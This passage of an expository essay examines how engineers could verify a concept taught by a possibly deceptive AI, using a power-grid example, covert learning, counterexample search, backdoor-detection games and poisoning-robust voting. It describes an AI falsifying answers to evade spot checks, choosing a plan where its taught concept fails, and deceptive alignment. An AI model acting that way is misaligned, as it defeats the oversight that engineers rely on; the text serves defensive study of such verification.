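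Goldwasser and colleagues show that a prover can sometimes demonstrate that no better rule exists. Suppose the engineers consider only rules of the form "a configuration survives if its slack is above some cut-off". The AI claims that every such rule is wrong at least 10% of the time. As evidence, it says that 10% of all configurations have slack below 20 and survived, and that another 10% have slack above 30 and failed. A cut-off of 20 or more gets all the low-slack survivors wrong, and a cut-off below 20 gets all the high-slack failures wrong. The AI's claim therefore follows from the two percentages, which the engineers can check on a modest random sample.

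For rules built from $d$ such cut-offs side by side, the number of cases the verifier needs grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, while the number needed to learn the rule grows with $d$. Ignoring constant factors, a rule with 10,000 cut-offs would take something like 100 cases to check and 10,000 to learn. But Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a set of rules for which checking takes about as many cases as learning. Nobody can tell in advance whether a newly invented concept will take fewer cases to check than to learn. The proof with cut-offs also shows only that slack is the best rule of its own form. It doesn't compare slack with a concept that combines slack and controller speed.

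Interaction can also reduce the work of scoring. Couteau and colleagues separate the work of obtaining a case from the work of evaluating it. For the engineers, evaluating a case might mean spending a day reconstructing an old outage. Let $g$ be the gap between claims that the auditor should accept and claims that she should reject. The model's owner evaluates on the order of $1/g^2$ cases, and the auditor checks only about $1/g$ of them herself. With a gap of one percentage point, she evaluates roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, again ignoring constants. She still has to collect all 10,000 real cases, because no exchange with the owner can reduce that number unless the rate in question is close to 0% or 100%.

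The engineers and the AI also have to classify outcomes the same way. If they differ on 2% of outcomes, for instance because they disagree about whether a brief voltage drop counts as a failure, the method needs a gap of more than four points. That is several times the size of the fault in the example.

Another technique from Goldwasser and colleagues lets a verifier use answers from a prover she does not trust. She sends it a long list of questions, mixing in at random some whose answers she already knows. The prover cannot tell which ones they are, so it risks exposure whenever it lies. Suppose the engineers ask the AI for the outcomes of 500 configurations and already know 50 of them. If the AI falsifies ten answers without knowing which ones they can check, it escapes detection about 35% of the time. If it needs to falsify only one, it escapes 90% of the time, so the method is much better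 at detecting repeated lying than a single lie.

### A teacher that has not seen the plan

The remaining influence is the AI's knowledge of the plan, and the engineers may be able to remove that too. They could have one AI propose the plan and another teach the concept without seeing the plan. The teacher could then include the plan in the divergence region only by luck. In the example, if the plan is equally likely to be any of the 1,024 configurations, the chance is 1 in 128.

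The proposer must not know the concept either, because it could then look for a plan that the concept misjudges. The simplest safeguard is to seal the plan before the lessons begin. If the proposer and the teacher are copies of the same model and are given the same grid and budget, they might well arrive at similar plans. The teacher could then work out the proposer's plan, which it isn't supposed to know.

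Knowledge of the plan can leak in small amounts. The argument for limiting the reuse of test cases also applies here, so each yes-or-no fact about the plan can at most double the teacher's chance of including that plan. Seven such facts can raise the chance from 1 in 128 to certainty, and in the example they would be the seven features that make slack fail. The engineers could easily reveal these features through their questions. An engineer who asks whether slack still works with fast controllers and heavy imports reveals two facts about the plan.

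Cryptographers have studied how to ask questions without revealing their purpose. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, imagine a biologist, Alice, who wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity. A colleague she does not trust, Bob, has to record her experiments. Bob should learn nothing about the model she arrives at, or even about the kinds of model she is considering, and she should notice if he falsifies the results.

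Alice writes each experiment as a string of bits and adds a mask made from random examples, a secret, and random noise. The masked string looks random to anyone with limited computing power, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem called learning parity with noise is as hard as researchers believe. Alice uses her secret to recover what she needs from the answers. In some rounds she sends masked or random questions that let her check Bob's honesty against examples she already trusts. Bob cannot distinguish these rounds from the others, so he cannot lie only when he isn't being checked.

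Canetti and Karchmer prove this for particular types of function, including decision trees of moderate size. When the engineers order experiments from a laboratory or ask an AI to look up outcomes, they could borrow the idea by hiding the few configurations they care about among many others. Copying the full method would be difficult, because a grid with randomly set switches may be impossible to build. Canetti and Karchmer mention a similar problem in chemistry, where a query may call for an unstable compound. More fundamentally, a scrambled question would protect the plan but make the lesson impossible, because a teacher has to understand a question to explain anything, whereas Bob only reports results.

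Splitting the questions among several AIs may be more practical. In *Locally Covert Learning*, Holmgren and Jawale (2023) distribute a learner's queries among several servers and limit what the servers can learn even if all but one collude. Engineers could ask one AI about controllers and another about imports, so that neither is asked about both. This protection fails if all the AIs share what they were asked.

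Keeping the plan secret has a drawback even when it works, because the teacher doesn't know which concept the engineers will need. It may spend weeks on slack when the plan depends on how the controllers react to one another, or it may have to teach everything it knows about grids. The engineers can narrow the subject by describing the general type of plan, but every detail they add reveals part of what they are trying to hide.

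Sometimes they have no choice. The AI that designed the plan may be the only one that can explain why it should work, and it may have developed the concept while designing the plan. The AI can then choose the concept and the plan to suit each other, even if the plan is sealed first, so the 1 in 128 figure no longer applies.

The engineers can recover a little independence by waiting until the AI has committed to slack and then choosing at random which of ten districts the plan must serve. If plans with the seven dangerous features are feasible in only one of those districts, an AI that was relying on them will be unable to use them nine times in ten. But the engineers must be willing to accept a plan for any of the ten, and a deceptive AI that expects the random choice will look for a flaw it can build into a plan for every district.

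## Searching for cases where the concept fails

Random draws rarely reveal a small fault. If predictions based on slack are wrong for seven of the 1,023 configurations the engineers can test, they need 437 draws for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. They can find one much faster by searching for configurations where slack might fail, as long as the AI that taught slack doesn't do the search.

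### The search as an algorithm

The search starts from a list of surviving concepts, which should contain slack and some rivals to it, such as "slack protects a configuration unless its controllers are fast". The engineers then repeat these steps:

1. Find a configuration on which the surviving concepts give different answers.
2. Get the true outcome from the answer key.
3. Discard every concept that gave the wrong answer.
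4. Stop if the remaining concepts agree about the plan, or if no case within reach can separate them.

One bad outcome shouldn't eliminate a concept, because a storm can bring down even a sound configuration. The version of this loop in *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (2020) drops a candidate only when the evidence establishes that it is worse than the others.

Computer scientists call the question in step 2 a membership query because it asks whether a particular case belongs to a concept. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares it with the equivalence query, in which a learner proposes a whole rule and receives either a yes or a counterexample. Nobody can answer an equivalence query about the grid, but Angluin offers a practical substitute, which is to test the proposed rule on random cases and treat any mistake as the counterexample.

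Angluin's results show that finding the first counterexample is the hard part. Suppose a configuration collapses whenever it contains one of several dangerous combinations of features. Given one collapsed configuration, a learner can isolate a dangerous combination by removing features one at a time and asking whether the configuration still collapses, which takes at most one question per feature. Without a counterexample, the learner may have to try almost every configuration. If only one of $2^n$ configurations fails, finding it can take up to $2^n - 1$ questions, or 1,023 for ten features. The engineers have an easier task than Angluin's learner because they only need to know whether slack fails on the plan, so they know where to look.

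Machine-learning researchers use the same loop, which they call disagreement-based active learning, to reduce the number of labels they need. *Activized Learning* (2011) defines the region of disagreement as the cases on which at least two surviving concepts differ. If the correct concept is on the list, testing a case outside the region adds nothing, because the survivors all give the same answer and it must be right. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) shows that the number of labels grows only logarithmically when some candidate is perfect and good candidates disagree on few cases.

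But if the correct concept is missing from the list, the search may skip the cases that would expose the fault, so the engineers also need random draws.

### A walk towards the plan

Suppose the plan has all ten features of the small grid, and seven of them together cause a collapse. The engineers don't know which features matter, or whether any do. They suspect that slack has an exception of the form "unless all of these features hold". Ten features give 1,023 possible exceptions, so the list has 1,024 concepts, including slack with no exception. The plan counts as bad under every concept with an exception and as good only under plain slack.

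The engineers start from a tested configuration that has five of the features and survived, which rules out the 31 exceptions made up only of those features. They then add the missing features one at a time, keeping enough slack on the lines throughout. The table shows how many concepts first predict a collapse at each step.

| Features present | Concepts that first predict a collapse here |
|---|---|
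| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 64 |
| 8 | 128 |
| 9 | 256 |
| 10 (the plan) | 512 |

The concepts on the list disagree from the first step, but most of the disagreement is close to the plan. Slack and the correct concept first disagree at the step that adds the last of the seven dangerous features. Suppose the starting configuration lacks three dangerous features and two harmless ones. If the engineers add a harmless one last, they see a collapse before they reach the plan. Adding the five missing features in random order gives them a 40% chance of finding the fault with four questions, compared with about 3% for four random draws.

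They can be sure of finding it by testing all ten configurations that differ from the plan in one feature. The walk has already covered one, so nine remain. Removing a dangerous feature saves the grid and removing a harmless one doesn't, so the grid survives in seven of the ten and collapses in three. Only the correct concept fits that pattern. They have then found the fault and identified its cause with thirteen questions in all.

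These ten cases are so informative because each splits the original list almost in half, with 511 concepts predicting a collapse and 513 predicting survival. A configuration with five features splits it 31 to 993, so it is not enough to test just any case on which the concepts disagree. At the start, the concepts disagree on every configuration with at least one feature, so drawing at random from those configurations is hardly better than drawing at random from the whole grid. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) describes a problem on which every method that draws uniformly from the region of disagreement performs poorly.

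If the fault occurs only when all ten features are present, all ten neighbours of the plan survive, and no case except the plan itself can distinguish slack from the correct concept. But the engineers can then adopt a neighbour, which they have seen survive, unless the AI can show that the feature it lacks is worth the risk.

### Who should write the hard cases

Experts on power grids know how real networks have failed and can tell which configurations are realistic, but their work is expensive. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes a 2020 project in which Matt Gardner and colleagues had the creators of datasets edit test examples by hand, in small ways that usually changed the correct answer. Later researchers used language models for the editing because manual work was expensive. Experts are also limited by the concepts they already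 have.

Fixed rules for editing the records take less work. Before the first lesson, the engineers could decide to change one feature of each record, raise every load by a tenth, or combine two features that no record combines. The AI can't influence rules that the engineers chose before it taught them anything. But the rules cover only the changes that the engineers thought to include.

A separate AI rewarded for finding failures can adapt its search as it goes. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to write prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in another model, with success rates above 80%. Adapting seems to matter a great deal. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looked for harmless-looking instructions that lead computer-operating agents to do damage. Between 68.8% and 86.2% of the successful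 instructions needed revision based on what the agent did with an earlier version, so a list of hard cases written without that feedback would have missed most of them.

The searching AI may also overlook the same cases as the teacher, especially if the same developers trained both on similar data. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, acknowledge that their automated auditor cannot test a scenario it cannot imagine. They found an open model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 interchangeable as auditors. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but interchangeable auditors may also miss the same faults.

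The engineers can measure part of this problem by having someone write several concepts with known errors and counting how many errors the searcher finds. A searcher that misses half of them is a poor guide to slack. Even a searcher that finds them all may miss faults people don't know how to invent, so the engineers should still add cases from experts and fixed rules. They could also use a rival teacher, which a later section discusses.

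### How the choice of questions changes the score

Hong and Roth measured how much a test result depends on the method of writing the questions. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-4 answered each question and explained its answer. Twenty-eight volunteers then predicted its answers to altered versions of 50 questions, first without the explanation and then with it.

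Each question had seven altered versions. Three language models each wrote one freely. The other four followed set methods: replacing a key term with a related one, changing a quantifier such as "all" to "some", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption. GPT-4 used a template to write the reversed assumptions. The percentages below are based on 100 questions per method.

| How the question was altered | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
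|---|---|---|
| Freely, by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Freely, by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Freely, by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| All methods | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With the same explanations, an examiner who used only changed quantifiers would have reported a score of 84%, and one who used only reversed assumptions would have reported 40%. These scores differ by too much to be chance. The differences in how much the explanations helped are much less certain, because six points is only six answers in a hundred. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while they gave two more correct answers in every hundred.

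But a hard question isn't necessarily a good test of a concept. The volunteers' notes suggest they struggled when a question changed a condition that the explanation never mentioned. Similarly, an engineer could get an edited case wrong because slack implies the wrong answer or because it implies no answer, and the examiner should record which.

Language models were poor substitutes for the volunteers. Explanations raised a weaker model's average accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger model's by about 15, and the two models gained most on different kinds of question. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The engineers should therefore not rely on a language model to judge which cases they will find hard.

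### What automated searches have found

Developers of language models also have to find failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive output. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most extreme results. It then makes small changes to those prompts and accepts a changed prompt only if its result is at least as extreme as the least extreme of the 100. Each round reaches results about ten times rarer than the last.

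For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the method took 3,700 evaluations to estimate that 0.023% of prompts would produce at least 6,000 tokens (word fragments). In the last round, about 23% of the prompts did so. A random sample of 3,700 prompts would contain fewer than one such prompt on average.

Skapars and Manino searched small open models differently, by steering their replies towards a behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. They mixed a model's normal word probabilities with those it produced when told to behave that way. They needed between 11 and 898 ordinary replies, with a median of 48.5, to match the score of one steered reply. The engineers cannot steer a grid like this and can only change the configurations they test. When Skapars and Manino improved only the messages sent to a model, its average score for encouraging self-harm rose from 51% to 66%, compared with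 99.5% when they steered its replies.

These yields are hard to compare. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that researchers had not compared many of the available methods in equivalent settings. The methods also all rely on getting answers quickly. A model replies in seconds, but an outage may take a day to reconstruct.

Eshra and colleagues' method also needs a graded result to show whether the search is getting closer to a failure. In the grid example, recording only survival or collapse doesn't show this, because configurations survive even with six of the seven dangerous features. If the engineers also record how far the voltage swings after a line fails, they may see the swings grow as the dangerous features accumulate. They could then follow that trend without having listed the right concept in advance.

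### Separate scores for random and searched cases

Suppose slack is wrong on 2 of 300 random cases and on 3 of 13 searched ones. From the random cases, the engineers can estimate an error rate of about 0.7% in the pool. The searched cases show that slack fails right next to the plan. Combining them gives 5 errors in 313 cases, or 1.6%, which is not a good estimate of the error rate either in the pool or near the plan. The combined figure would rise if the engineers tested more configurations near the fault and fall if they added easy ones, so an AI could hide the three failures by suggesting a larger test with more easy cases.

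The engineers should therefore use the random cases to estimate the error rate and investigate every failure among the searched cases, whatever the total score. A confirmed collapse in a case that differs from the plan by one feature is a reason to withhold approval, even if slack predicted all 300 random cases correctly. Finding no errors in thirteen searched cases gives little information about how often slack fails elsewhere.

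Eshra and colleagues make the same distinction between finding failures and measuring their frequency. An ordinary search moves towards prompts that cause failures, so it can't measure how common they are. Their method can estimate a rate because it records how much rarer the results become in each round. But the rate depends on how the method generates its prompts. Changing the small language model that shaped the random prompts changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues found that the estimates agreed with direct sampling where they checked, but they make no claim about the accuracy of estimates for much rarer events.

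*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses test results to forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries. The researchers measured how likely each query was to cause a failure and extrapolated from the highest probabilities. This method helps the engineers less than it helps a developer who expects more queries like those already tested, because the AI may have deliberately chosen a plan unlike any recorded case.

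### When the best cases are as hard to check as the plan

The engineers may be unable to get all thirteen answers that the search requires. The ten most informative configurations each differ from the plan in only one feature, so trying one on the live grid could be almost as dangerous as trying the plan, and the existing simulators cover neither these configurations nor the plan. Angluin describes a milder version of this problem in medicine, where a program may be unable to produce an X-ray of a tumour with the particular features it needs to ask about. She suggests asking the expert about a general description instead. The engineers could ask about fast controllers combined with heavy imports in this way, but only if they knew an expert who understood such networks.

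A better option is to test smaller or faster consequences. Suppose a rival concept implies that the plan will fail because its controllers react to one another. The voltage should then probably start to swing soon after a disturbance, long before the grid collapses. The engineers could connect twenty of the controllers on a test bench, cause a small disturbance, and watch for a few seconds. The AI should have to state in writing beforehand what slack implies for this test, because otherwise it can dismiss any swings as irrelevant to slack.

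Such a test is useful only to the extent that the bench behaves like the grid. An interaction that needs thousands of controllers may not appear among twenty, so a test without violent swings is weak evidence of safety. A violent swing is more informative because it reveals a mechanism that the concept of slack leaves out, though the engineers would still have to find out whether that mechanism can bring down the full grid.

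### When a targeted search is no better than a random one

The search on the grid was quick because the engineers assumed that the fault followed a certain kind of pattern. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that without such an assumption, a targeted audit can lose its advantage. Their auditor tests whether a web platform's model outputs yes equally often for two groups of people. The platform answers each question with its model's real output, but after the audit it may switch to any model that gives the same answers to those questions. Such changes do happen. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

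Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of the two groups that the auditor has asked about. If the platform may use any function at all, the difference between the groups' rates of yes answers can still vary over a range of

$$2 - (a + b)$$

The difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a range of 2 means complete ignorance. After an audit of 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8. The formula doesn't depend on which people the auditor chose or what answers she received. A random sample therefore limits the platform as much as any search that audits the same number of people in each group.

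The theorem applies to a finite set of possible inputs, yes-or-no answers, and measures that compare two groups whose members the auditor can identify. Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit any audit set and still behave almost however the platform likes elsewhere. They conclude that random sampling is again the best an auditor can do. But the extension gives only a minimum for the remaining range, so it seems to leave open whether a targeted audit could do slightly better.

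Targeting can help when the platform's options are more limited. In a simulation with 1,000 possible inputs, Godinot and colleagues considered models that could memorise only some of the answers. Well-chosen questions worked better than random ones, but the advantage shrank as the models' capacity to memorise grew. For an audit of 100 inputs, it disappeared once the models could memorise more than about 70% of the answers. In experiments on real data, switching to the type of model that was hardest to audit usually reduced the platform's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

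The theorem doesn't apply directly to the engineers' case, because the grid won't change its behaviour after the test and they are asking about a single plan. But they also rely on ruling out most concepts in advance. Ten yes-or-no features allow $2^{1024}$ different rules, and the search succeeded with thirteen questions because the engineers considered only 1,024 of them.

Before the test, the AI can also choose, from many concepts that predict equally well, the one that suits it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes developers who do this with models, producing many and presenting the one that suits them. Rebuilding the chosen model from the same code and data would not expose the selection, because nobody has altered the model. The paper proposes combining audits of code and data with pre-registration, in which the developer declares the selection procedure in advance.

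The engineers could likewise ask the AI, before it sees the plan, to state how it will choose a concept. They should keep their list of rival concepts secret until the AI has committed to both slack and the plan. An AI that knows the list can look for a fault that none of the listed concepts describes.

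## Checking the concept at the plan itself

The engineers may have tested every configuration near the plan that they could safely try and still not know whether slack gives the right answer for the plan. More tests of the same kind would only improve their estimate of how reliable slack is elsewhere. They can also start from the plan, work out without the AI's help which verdict the verified cases support, and compare that verdict with the one slack gives.

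### A game about one altered answer

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in computer programs as a game between an attacker and a defender, played with a class $F$ of functions that answer yes or no. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a program behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function $f$ from the class and a probability distribution $D$ over inputs.
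2. A random draw from $D$ fixes the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$, but the two may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger.
5. The defender has to say which pair she received. She can read the whole function and run it on random inputs, but she never sees the other function.

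A defender who guesses wins half the time. She can do better only because the trigger is random. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that an attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they disagree. The defender could not then tell which function was the original.

It also matters that, under the rules, the attacker must choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class answers yes to exactly one of 1,024 equally likely inputs. Then $f$ almost always answers no to the trigger, so the altered function must almost always answer yes. The defender can detect this because a random input gets a yes only once in 1,024 times. If the attacker could see the trigger first, it could choose the function that answers yes there, then remove that exception by moving the yes to another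 random input. Whether or not the function was altered, the defender would receive a function with one yes in a random place and an unrelated random input, so she could only guess.

### VC dimension and the limit on detection

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension again measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

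Rules of the form "a configuration survives if its slack is above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1. They can predict either outcome for a single configuration: if its slack is 25, a cut-off of 20 predicts survival and a cut-off of 30 predicts failure. But for two configurations with slack of 20 and 40, no cut-off predicts that the first survives and the second fails. If the rules can also set an upper limit, the VC dimension is 2, because they can produce all four patterns of survival and failure on two configurations but can't produce "survives, fails, survives" on three with increasing slack.

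The 1,024 concepts in the search example are plain slack and every exception of the form "unless all of these features hold". Together they have a VC dimension of 9, because they can produce every pattern on nine of the ten configurations that lack exactly one feature, but not on any set of ten configurations.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that she can guarantee is

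$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the formula is exact only up to a constant factor, but the proof gives explicit limits. If $d$ is the VC dimension, some defence wins with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$, and no defence can guarantee more than $1-(d-1)\varepsilon/2$. Guessing wins with probability at least one half. The table applies these limits to a class with a VC dimension of 9 and 1,024 equally likely configurations.

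| Configurations on which the functions may differ | Winning probability the proof guarantees | Upper limit for any defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 50% | 97% |
| 32 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 128 | 50% | 50% |

This game and random testing could complement each other, because small alterations are the easiest to detect in the game, while random testing is best at finding large faults.

The limit on the class matters as much as the size of the alteration. If the attacker could use any rule on ten yes-or-no features, the VC dimension would be 1,024, and no defence could guarantee much more than 50% even if the two functions differed on only one configuration. As with the engineers' own list of concepts, if every rule is allowed, the answers in other cases give no information about the case in question.

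### Why a vote can expose the alteration

The defender predicts what the original function would have answered on the input she was given. If her prediction differs from the answer given by the function she has, she concludes that someone has altered it. But she has to learn from that same function, which may be the altered one.

She therefore learns from small samples. When the two functions differ on one configuration in 1,024, the proof uses samples of 204. Each has at most a 20% chance of including the altered answer. A known prediction method gets at most about 4% of random cases wrong when it learns from a sample without that answer. Larger samples would make the predictions more accurate but would also be more likely to include the altered answer.

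She repeats this with independent samples and takes a majority vote. With five samples, the chance that at least three include the altered answer is at most about 6%, and it becomes negligible with enough samples. But voting doesn't help with an input that is hard to predict from any small sample, because most of the votes may be wrong for the same reason. The guarantee in the table therefore stays at 87% however many votes she takes.

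### Separately taught groups of engineers

The engineers could similarly divide their verified configurations at random among seven groups of colleagues who have had no lessons from the AI. Each group would study its own cases and their outcomes, work out a rule, and use it to judge the plan. The engineers would then compare the majority verdict with the verdict based on slack.

This is only an analogy with the game. The grid's true behaviour corresponds to the original function, slack to the altered one, and the plan to the trigger. The groups have one advantage over the defender, because they learn from real outcomes rather than from the suspect function.

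The vote could expose a concept with a suspicious exemption. Suppose the AI teaches that a configuration needs slack of at least 30, except that 10 is enough when it combines fast controllers, heavy imports and a ring layout. The plan has all three features and slack of 12. Such configurations actually need 30 too, but so few of the recorded ones have all three features that the exemption never caused an error in the test. Groups that learn from the records will probably find the cut-off of 30 but not the exemption, so most will predict that the plan fails.

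The vote is much less useful against the fault in the earlier example, where slack protects every configuration except those with seven particular features. That exception is in the grid, and the AI has left it out of the concept. Suppose the engineers have 210 verified configurations, drawn at random from the 1,023 other than the plan, and give 30 to each group. Each group has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the seven bad configurations. Even if every group that saw one voted against the plan, four or more groups would do so only about 1.5% of the time. The rest of the time, the majority would endorse the plan, giving the engineers another mistaken reason to trust slack.

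The engineers should therefore do more than count votes. If a single group votes against the plan, it may be the only one whose records include a relevant collapse, so the other groups should look at that case before anyone dismisses the result.

The engineers could also check the suspicious exemption in two ways that take less work. Christiano and colleagues describe a defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The defender flags an input if it follows a path so long that few random inputs would follow it. This takes no more time than running the tree once, although the proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely. The engineers could likewise ask which clause of the written concept determines the verdict on the plan, and how many of the test cases depended on that clause. If the plan passes only because of an exemption that applied to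 two of 300 cases, the other 298 correct predictions provide little support for approving it.

The other check uses slightly different versions of the concept. In the formal game, a defender can randomly pick a function close to the one she was given and compare the two functions' answers on the input, which works nearly as well as voting. The engineers could slightly change the cut-offs in slack, or remove one exemption at a time, and keep the versions that fit the records about as well. Removing the exemption for ring layouts would barely change the test score but would reverse the verdict on the plan. Neither check would reveal an exception that the AI never mentioned, unless the engineers happened to think of it.

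### What the theorem assumes about the plan and the people

The guarantee for the vote holds only if the adversary did not choose the case. The attacker in the game may see the trigger before altering the function, so the guarantee still holds if the teacher knows the plan. But an AI that studied the grid, found a configuration where slack fails and proposed it as the plan has chosen the trigger, so the guarantee does not apply.

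The engineers could satisfy the condition by drawing the plan at random from the same pool as the verified cases. But such a plan would usually be an ordinary configuration, and they consulted the AI to find a better one.

The formula doesn't show how many cases each group needs, because it requires a known VC dimension and nobody can list the rules that a group of engineers might come up with. The engineers can instead test each group on verified cases that it has not seen. If a group gets only 60% of those right, its vote is weak evidence about the plan. A group may well score that low, because the engineers turned to the AI after failing to find an adequate concept themselves.

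They could make the groups more accurate by telling them about slack but leaving them to find the cut-offs and exceptions, but the groups would then be more likely to overlook whatever slack leaves out. Groups with the same training may also make the same mistake even when they work from different records, and voting can't correct a mistake they share.

The theorem also assumes that the samples and the trigger come from the same distribution. Like the earlier bound on future plans, it therefore guarantees nothing about a plan from outside the pool. If no recorded configuration has thousands of fast controllers, seven groups can agree about a plan that does, even though none of them has relevant evidence.

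Christiano and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own analogy. They designed the game to study deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training and badly when it detects that training is over. Such an AI would not misbehave on an input picked at random. They also worry that learning a replacement model from scratch could reproduce the problem, since learning produced the deceptive model. The engineers would face the same difficulty if their groups relied on copies of the AI that taught slack.

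### If someone has tampered with the verified cases

Separate groups also help when a few of the records may be false. Christiano and colleagues adapted their voting method from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), which considers an adversary that knows which case the learner will have to judge and can replace a share $\eta$ of the learner's examples with anything. When the class contains a perfect rule, the best achievable error rate is proportional to $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 9 and one false record in a thousand, this is about 0.9% if the constant factor is ignored.

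The result is worse when no rule is perfect, as is likely on a real grid. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that the tampering can then add an error proportional to $\sqrt{d\eta}$, about 9% for the same figures. The learner also has to use randomness to do that well, because an adversary can force any learner without it to make at least about twice as many errors as the best rule, as Hanneke and colleagues had already shown. This gives the engineers a reason to divide the records at random and keep the division secret from the AI.

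The size of the majority shows how much tampering the verdict could withstand. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) describes a method by Levine and Feizi that splits the data into separate groups and trains one model on each, so that each false record reaches only one model. If seven models vote five to two, one false record can change at most one vote, which would still leave a majority of four to three. Two false records in different groups could reverse the result.

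This guarantees that the verdict is stable, but the verdict may still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) offers a stronger guarantee, that a particular prediction is correct. It holds if the corrupted share of the examples is within a stated limit and the class under consideration contains the correct concept. The engineers could estimate the corrupted share by checking some of the records, but they have no comparable way to check whether the class contains the correct concept.

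### Withholding a verdict unless every surviving concept agrees

A majority vote always produces a verdict, even when the evidence is thin. The engineers can instead require agreement among the surviving concepts, which are the ones on their list that fit all the tested cases. They approve the plan only if all of these concepts predict that the plan will be safe, and reject it if all of them predict failure. If the concepts disagree, the engineers leave the question undecided.

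*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proves that this rule never gives a wrong answer if the correct concept is on the list and every recorded outcome is accurate. This holds for each individual case, including one chosen by an adversary, so it is more relevant to the plan than a guarantee about the average.

They also prove that no other error-free rule can decide more cases. Whenever two surviving concepts disagree about a case, either could be correct, so any rule that answered would risk being wrong.

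The cost is the number of undecided cases. If $|C|$ is the number of concepts on the list, $|X|$ the number of possible cases and $m$ the number of random tests, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of cases that the rule can decide is at least

$$1-\frac{1}{m}\left(\ln 2\cdot\min(|C|,|X|)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

After 300 tests, with $\delta$ at 5%, a list of ten concepts leaves at most about 3% of cases undecided. A list of 100 could leave up to 24% undecided, and the formula gives no guarantee for the list of 1,024. A longer list is more likely to include the correct concept, but it also creates more opportunities for disagreement.

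If the list is infinite, the rule may be unable to decide anything. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which every candidate on the list is a straight line separating two groups of points, which lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. However many points someone tests, some of the remaining lines disagree about practically every new one. If the points instead form bell-shaped clusters, the share left undecided shrinks as the number of tests grows.

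These shares describe cases drawn from the same pool as the tests. The plan is more likely than most of those cases to be undecided, because it is new and the AI may have chosen it for that reason. In the search example, only plain slack predicts that the plan will survive. If the engineers see one collapse that plain slack can't explain, they can eliminate plain slack and reject the plan. But they can never approve the plan under the unanimity rule, because no test elsewhere can eliminate the exception that requires all ten features.

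The engineers can't approve anything unless they judge that exception implausible and leave it off the list. The rule still relies on their judgement, but it requires them to state which possibilities they are ignoring.

The engineers can often apply it without a full list. El-Yaniv and Wiener's method for straight-line rules adds the new case to the records twice, once with each possible answer, and checks each time whether some line still fits all the data. If a line fits both versions, the case is undecided. The engineers could likewise suppose that the plan fails and ask colleagues to find a reasonable concept that explains both this failure and all the known outcomes. If someone finds one, the engineers should withhold approval. If nobody does, the plan may be safe, or people may not have thought of the right concept.

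Bad records also weaken the guarantee, because a single one can eliminate the correct concept. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that when even the best rule is wrong on a share $\eta$ of cases, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and unnecessary abstentions below a limit proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$. If the best concept is wrong on 1% of cases, this limit is about 10%, again ignoring the constant.

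### Abstaining on cases an adversary chose

*Beyond Perturbations* is mainly about a learner that gets correctly labelled examples from one distribution and must then judge a batch of new cases from anywhere, including cases picked by an adversary that knows the learner's method. The learner finds a rule that fits the examples. It then looks for a second rule that agrees with the first on all the examples but disagrees with it on many of the new cases, and abstains wherever the two differ. It repeats this search until every rule that agrees with the first on the examples also agrees with it on all but a small share of the remaining cases.

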